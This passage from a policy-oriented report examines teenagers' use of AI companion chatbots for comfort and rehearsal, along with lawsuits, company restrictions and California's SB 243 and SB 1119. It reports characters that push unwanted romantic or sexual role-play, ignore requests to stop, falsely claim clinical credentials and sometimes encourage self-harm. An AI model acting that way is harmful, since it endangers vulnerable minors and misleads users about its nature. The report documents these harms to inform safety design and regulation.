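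These users moved between characters as their moods and interests changed, and did not usually describe a lasting bond with one companion. One said their favourite was whichever character was in the latest show they were watching. Of the users under 18, 59% had created at least one character. Blake and colleagues identified three broad purposes, which they call restoration, exploration and transformation.

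*Restoration* means seeking comfort, often for something specific, such as an exam, a break-up or a period. In one post, a character comforted a user who was feeling down and suggested talking to a friend at school. Critics of companions would like them to behave this way, although it is unclear from the post whether the user took the advice.

*Exploration* includes writing stories, but also teasing, insulting and fighting characters. One character, Alice the Bully, had more than 316 million chats. Some users complained that characters who were supposed to be mean would "suddenly have morals". They wanted characters that would not turn nice to please them, and anyone who needs a realistic practice partner wants the same. Most 11- to 15-year-olds in the experiment by Kim and colleagues preferred a friend-like chatbot, but they were choosing a chatbot to confide in. Teenagers may want a character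 to oppose them in a story but reassure them after a bad day.

*Transformation* means trying out identities or working through difficult experiences. In the uses closest to Dana's, teenagers create characters based on people they know. Users mentioned an English teacher, a crush, an annoying younger sister and a trio of "fake friends" who leave the user out. Blake and colleagues compare this to psychodrama, a form of therapy in which people act out their problems. The comparison is reasonable, but users wrote little in their posts about what happened in these chats and nothing about whether the real relationships improved.

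A home-made copy also behaves the way its maker describes it. If Dana writes that Leo is a liar who never admits anything, she will practise with that version of him and may be unprepared for the real Leo, who thinks he had permission and is frightened of failing.

Enthusiasts on a company's own server are likely to describe its product favourably. Hardly any of them mentioned boyfriend or girlfriend characters, although these are popular on the platform. Blake and colleagues suggest that privacy or stigma may explain this. Even these users had reservations about unsupervised use of Character.AI. In a poll on the server with about 4,000 votes, 57% chose 17 as the minimum age for it.

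### Whose experiences are missing

People with a problem have more reason to post than people without one, so posts can make problems look much more common than they are. Suppose that 1,000 teenagers use an app and 50 of them have a serious problem with it. If half of those 50 write about it, and 2% of the others write about their own experiences, 25 posts will describe a serious problem and 19 will not. More than half the posts will then describe a serious problem, although only 5% of users have one.

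The large Reddit study probably added to this imbalance. Namvarpour and colleagues told the model to prioritise passages about topics such as dependence, distress, being unable to stop and replacing human support. Their search list contained hundreds of words and phrases, but none for practising or rehearsing. A teenager who rehearsed an apology, made it and thought no more about it was unlikely to appear in the results. The researchers say their findings do not estimate how common these experiences are.

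Ages are uncertain too. The model identified teenagers' posts from clues such as mentions of homework, parents and exams. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of the posts it labelled as teenagers' were labelled correctly, but it missed about a quarter of teenagers' posts. Even the correct labels were judgements based on the text, because nobody verified the writers' ages. In the study of 318 posts, the researchers checked the model's choices by hand, but they still depended on what users wrote about themselves. On Discord, users could state a false age.

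### Where surveys and posts agree and clash

In surveys and in their own accounts, many young people say that they use AI for emotional support and that they value not being judged. Some also describe characters behaving in unwelcome ways. In the 2025 companion survey, about a third of users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did.

Going by complaints from users on both Reddit and Discord, one reason may be that characters turned scenes romantic or sexual against the users' wishes, even when playing a parent or sibling. Some Reddit users said characters continued after being told to stop or told that the user was underage. This is harmful in itself, and it also makes such apps unsuitable for practising boundaries, because a teenager who rehearses saying no may learn that it makes no difference.

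Surveys and personal accounts differ most clearly on friendship. CSBA reports that 80% of companion users spend more time with real friends than with companions, while some Reddit users described losing friends. Both can be true, because the posts may come from a small minority. Time spent with friends is also a poor measure of whether companions replace them, since a teenager could spend every afternoon with friends and still take every disagreement to a chatbot. About a third of companion users had discussed something important with a companion instead of a person, which is closer to what critics fear, though some may have told someone later.

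Survey results on dependence are also mixed. Few young people said they couldn't live without ChatGPT, but Gallagher (2026), in *How Kids and Teen Actually Use AI*, reports that 20% of young AI users, and 42% of those who use it daily, would find it hard to go without AI. Zimmermann, in *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency*, treats such answers as a warning sign. They may be, but a student who relies on AI for homework could give the same answer as one who needs it for comfort. The Reddit posts show that difference much more clearly, although they cannot show how many teenagers are in each group.

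Survey respondents often report practising with chatbots, but few of the posts describe it. Practice may be too ordinary to write about, or respondents may use the word "practise" for almost any conversation with a chatbot. To find out, researchers could ask a representative group of teenagers to share some of their chats, count how many had prepared for a real conversation, and ask those teenagers whether that conversation took place.

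## Reported harms and the rules that followed

The most serious accounts involving teenagers and AI characters come from parents, in lawsuits and testimony to legislators. A single case can show that a harm is possible and how a product behaved at the time, but it can't show how common the harm is and rarely establishes what caused it.

### The Florida case

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024, after a long attachment to characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. According to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, Garcia alleged that the company lacked safety measures to keep him from forming an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot, which led him to withdraw from his family. She also alleged that the platform did not respond adequately when he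 began to express thoughts of self-harm.

In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee that the chatbot had engaged in sexual role-play and presented itself as a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist. She said that when her son, Setzer, confided suicidal thoughts, it never told him that it was not human and that he needed a person's help. This is one party's account. Setzer had also been struggling with his mental health, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

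The company said it cared deeply about users' safety, and the developers asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. Judge Anne Conway rejected some of those arguments in May 2025, according to a news report carried by MTSU, a university in Tennessee. Conway was "not prepared" to treat the chatbots' output as speech "at this stage", but found that the company could assert its users' right to receive it. A court deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what had happened.

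In January 2026 the two sides agreed to settle the case, along with four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. They did not immediately disclose the terms. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. There was no trial to test the evidence about causation.

Designers of practice tools work hard to keep a character in its role, and leaving the role counted as a failure in the study of the simulated student with ADHD. But if Garcia's account is right, the character in this case stayed in its role when it should have dropped it. A tool like Dana's therefore needs software outside the character that can end the scene. If Dana writes that she wants to hurt herself, that software should end the scene with Ms Harris and show a plain message directing her to a trusted adult and a crisis line, such as 988 in the United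 States.

### Other cases in official documents

*AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), lists several lawsuits by state authorities. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that its deceptive and addictive design hooked minors. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board sued the company, alleging that its character "Emilie" presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry. Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that its promotion of ChatGPT led people to believe the chatbot had clinical expertise.

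Like "Emilie" in the Pennsylvania suit, Ms Harris claims a profession she doesn't have. But Dana has read the scenario and wants a teacher to argue with rather than a teacher's advice, while someone who finds "Emilie" when looking for help may take the claim literally. A practice tool can keep role-play distinct from real advice by showing the scenario throughout and giving advice only through the coach.

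JCOTS also describes a study of chat logs from 19 people who said long chatbot use had severely harmed them. When they disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10%. The researchers chose these people because they reported harm, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary users.

In a second study, which did not rely on complaints, researchers posed to 25 chatbots as adolescents in a health emergency, such as suicidal thoughts or a sexual assault. General-purpose chatbots did much better than companion chatbots. They responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots, and referred the user to a specific source of help in 73.3% of cases, compared with 11.1%. The crises were simulated, and companies have changed their products since the 2025 tests.

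### What companies allow teenagers to do

Character.AI made the largest change. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November, and that it would introduce age checks (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, confirms the restriction in its guide to the app and lists a two-hour daily limit for teenagers.

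The table combines JCOTS's account of companies' measures with their likely effect on Dana, who is 15.

| Company | Measures for minors | Likely effect on the copied-project scene |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | No open-ended chat under 18 | She cannot improvise it with a character |
| OpenAI | Predicts users' ages, restricts chats for minors, scans for severe distress, lets parents link accounts | She can probably still ask ChatGPT to play Ms Harris |
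| Google | Stops its chatbot from simulating intimacy, expressing personal needs or acting as a companion | Ms Harris should be possible, but a frightened Leo might not be |
| Meta | Lets parents block AI characters and see the topics discussed | It depends on her parents |
| Snap | Lets parents switch off its chatbot, My AI | It depends on her parents |

The companies chose these measures themselves and can change them. JCOTS notes that outsiders have little information about how well they work, and that parents have to manage different settings on every product. Common Sense Media rates all of these companies' chatbots as high or unacceptable risks.

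### Is Dana's tool a companion under California law?

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, was among the first US laws on companion chatbots. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across several interactions.

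Dana's tool gives adaptive, human-like responses, but whether it can meet her social needs is debatable. It can't sustain a relationship with her if it forgets her after each scene, though the word "including" in the definition leaves it unclear whether that ability is required or only an example. A coach that remembers her from week to week would bring the tool closer to the definition.

SB 243 has no exemption for educational tools. Its three exemptions cover bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, certain video-game characters, and some voice-activated speakers. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims concludes that, outside these exemptions, a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether the law applies. A designer could present the exercise as a game, but the video-game exemption covers only bots that cannot discuss mental health or anything unrelated to the game,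 so Leo could not talk about panicking over his grades.

A general chatbot that plays Ms Harris on request seems to fit the definition more easily, because it can continue a relationship for months and people do not use it only for productivity. However, JCOTS reports concern among analysts that mainstream providers could escape such laws through their long list of exemptions.

It is easier to argue that a practice tool that does not retain a user's history falls outside New York's earlier law than outside SB 243. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the New York law refers to a chatbot's ability to retain that history or start conversations unprompted, while SB 243 refers to neither.

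If SB 243 does cover Dana's tool, its requirements are light. The operator must publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. When it knows a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the user is talking to AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. A 20-minute exercise would end before the first reminder was due. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

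### Adam's Law

California replaced much of this in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The office of Senator Padilla, the bill's author, attributes his death to coaching by ChatGPT, though this is not a court finding. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law.

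California had considered something closer to a ban. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2025 bill that would have kept minors from companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom promised a later bill that would let young people use AI safely. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then jointly proposed a ballot measure, but dropped it after other child-safety groups objected.

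Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition, so the uncertainty about practice tools remains. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the law exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for educational use and organisations that offer one only to their staff, but it has no such exemption for secondary schools. An Amazon manager could therefore rehearse a difficult conversation on an exempt tool, while a similar tool for Dana might have to comply in full. Legislators may have intended this, because the law exists to protect children, but it puts the most paperwork on the tools built for her age group.

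The main duties begin on 1 July 2027. Several would shape the scene itself if the law covers the tool.

| Rule for users under 18 | Effect on the exercise |
|---|---|
| One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the limits | Leaves room for six 20-minute scenes a day |
| Memory of earlier conversations off by default | Suits Leo, but may stop the coach from adjusting help from one week to the next |
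| No excessive praise or flattery | Supports an honest coach |
| No claims to be human or capable of emotion | Could catch Leo's fear, if a line spoken in role counts as a claim |
| No simulated romantic interest in the child | Rules out practising how to turn down a persistent admirer |
| No suggestion that the child needs to return frequently | Prevents the coach from urging daily practice |

For praise and the items listed below it, the law requires "reasonable measures" rather than perfect prevention. It makes no exception for role-play. A sensible reading would allow Leo to be scared of his father but forbid the app to tell Dana that it missed her, though no court has yet ruled on this. The rule on romance is harder to interpret in a way that allows useful practice. A girl who wants to practise refusing a romantic advance needs a character who makes one, and she may need that practice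 more than Dana needs hers.

The memory rule allows some storage. Users aged 16 and over can return to stored conversations if the company does not use them to build a lasting profile, and information needed for preferences, including "educational settings", does not count as memory. OpenAI wrote to Newsom that legislators had tried to preserve educational features, including responsible uses of memory. A coach that stores only Dana's current difficulty level might be allowed.

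The law also leaves a gap in privacy. It restricts what a company may do with a child user's personal information, but Dana's practice sessions contain an accusation against Leo, who is not a user and has not consented. A school could protect him by telling students to change names.

Before launching a chatbot for minors, operators must document a risk assessment and act on what they find. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Operators with revenue below $500 million do not need an independent audit before 2032, but they still need the assessment. A large company can avoid most of these duties by excluding under-18s, but a small company that makes practice tools for schools would lose all its users if it did the same.

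The change may also leave a gap in protection. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's specific duties towards known minors without setting a date, so under California's usual rule the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027. For the next six months, the law would apparently not require break reminders for teenagers, though the protocol on suicide and self-harm would still apply.

The experiments support some of these rules better than others. The limit on praise fits the finding that flattery made adults less willing to repair a relationship. JCOTS also cites an experiment with 3,000 people in which uncritical affirmation from AI made later conversations with people feel more effortful. This is some of the most direct evidence for the displacement argument. The audit of farewell messages gives a reason to forbid AI characters from pressuring users to stay. But no trial described here randomly assigned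 people to different amounts of daily use, so the one-hour and two-hour limits are cautious guesses.

### Other states and Congress

By the end of July 2026, according to JCOTS, legislators in 34 states had introduced about 100 chatbot bills that year and governors had signed 16. Adam's Law came later. Many of the proposals follow SB 243, so they are likely to be just as unclear about practice tools.

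JCOTS rejects a separate legal category for companions, arguing that the risks come from the underlying technology and from design features that companions share with tutors and general assistants. It cites a UK survey in which 79% of users aged 13 to 17 had used a companion, and ChatGPT was their preferred one. One of the survey's researchers concluded that rules for a special category of companion "will miss most of the actual use". JCOTS also describes a six-month interview study in which people who began with a task drifted into more intimate conversations, so a tool labelled for practice is not necessarily safe.

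JCOTS suggests that a legislature could exempt chatbots with built-in limits, for example on session length or on resuming earlier conversations with retained memory, instead of exempting them by purpose. This would suit Dana's exercise well, since a tool that ends after one scene and forgets the user could qualify. JCOTS also proposes a default model that avoids personal pronouns and simulated empathy, which would cause trouble for the exercise because Leo has to say "I" to defend himself.

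Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry in September 2025, ordering seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they assess and limit risks to children. Several bills were pending:

- The GUARD Act would ban minors from AI companions and require companies to verify users' ages.
- The SAFE BOTs Act would require disclosures and a break reminder after three hours, fund a four-year study of minors' mental health, and block states from passing laws on the same matters.
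- The KIDS Act, which had passed the House, would require disclosures, crisis resources and break reminders.

Another proposal, the CHATBOT Act, concerns advertising that implies a chatbot has a professional licence. The disclosure rules would hardly affect Dana, who already knows that Ms Harris is software. Under the GUARD Act, she could not use her tool at all if it met the definition of an AI companion, however short the scene or cold the characters.

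### Rapport with a purpose

Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker offer a more useful test than the label in *Risks and Consequences of Children’s Use of Social AI*, a viewpoint published in JAMA Pediatrics in May 2026. They argue that rapport should always serve a specific goal, such as effective tutoring or therapy, and never aim to "build attachment for its own sake". They want products for young people to build skills instead of dependence.

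By that standard, the coach may encourage Dana to try again after a bad start, because she will learn nothing if she gives up, but it must not tell her that it missed her. Other lines are harder to classify, such as telling Dana that it is proud of her. A designer could remove that line and see whether students practise less well. The trial that varied one model's friendliness suggests that designers could cut many such lines without making the coach less helpful.

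Radesky and colleagues also warn that teenagers with weak social skills, neurodivergence or strong fantasy interests may be especially drawn to immersive role-play. These teenagers are among the most likely to be offered a practice tool. For those who seek AI companionship, the article recommends working on the underlying difficulty through offline activities based on shared interests. The article is expert opinion and does not test whether practice tools or offline activities work.

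The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry is stricter. Its fact sheet for parents, *AI Chatbots* (2026), lists practising conversations among teenagers' reasons for using AI companions, but calls companions unsafe for children and urges parents to consider restricting or removing access. It advises discouraging teenagers from using them until they are mature enough. It also suggests that families use AI tools together, which would suit a practice scene well. Dana's mother could read the conversation with Ms Harris afterwards and say whether it would have persuaded her. The fact sheet does not discuss bounded practice tools, so we can only guess whether its warning applies to them.

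The American Psychological Association recommends specific safeguards for adolescents but cautions that age is "not a foolproof marker for maturity", in guidance quoted by JCOTS. Temperament, isolation, trauma and mental health also affect how a teenager reacts. So even if most 15-year-olds enjoy an exercise, a school should not assume it is safe for all of them.

### Would a ban do more harm than good?

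Critics object that bans also take away useful rehearsal. Shy teenagers who practised hard conversations on Character.AI lost that option in November 2025, along with teenagers who could not stop using it. Anyone the practice helped has lost something, but the size of the loss is unknown because the evidence that improvised rehearsal helps comes mostly from teenagers' own reports. JCOTS finds that the documented harms mostly involve romance, intimacy or mental health support. That supports strict limits on open-ended companions much more than limits on rehearsing a 20-minute argument with a teacher.

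The second objection, that teenagers who lose one service will move to a worse one, is plausible. JCOTS notes that users can get round many age checks, and the test with simulated emergencies shows how much protection varies between services. A teenager who leaves a companion app for a general chatbot may be better protected, but one who finds an obscure companion app with no age check may be worse off. Others may stop instead of switching, as a few Reddit users did when filters made their characters dull.

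None of the studies described here tracked where Character.AI's younger users went, but the company's cut-off makes such a study possible. Researchers could compare users who were just under 18 in November 2025 with users who had just turned 18, since the two groups differ little except in what the app allowed them to do. Phone records from before and after the change would show whether the younger group replaced the app with other companions, general chatbots or time with friends. Researchers could also ask both groups how many difficult conversations they had started with real people. However, companies hold much of the data, and users would have to agree to share theirs.
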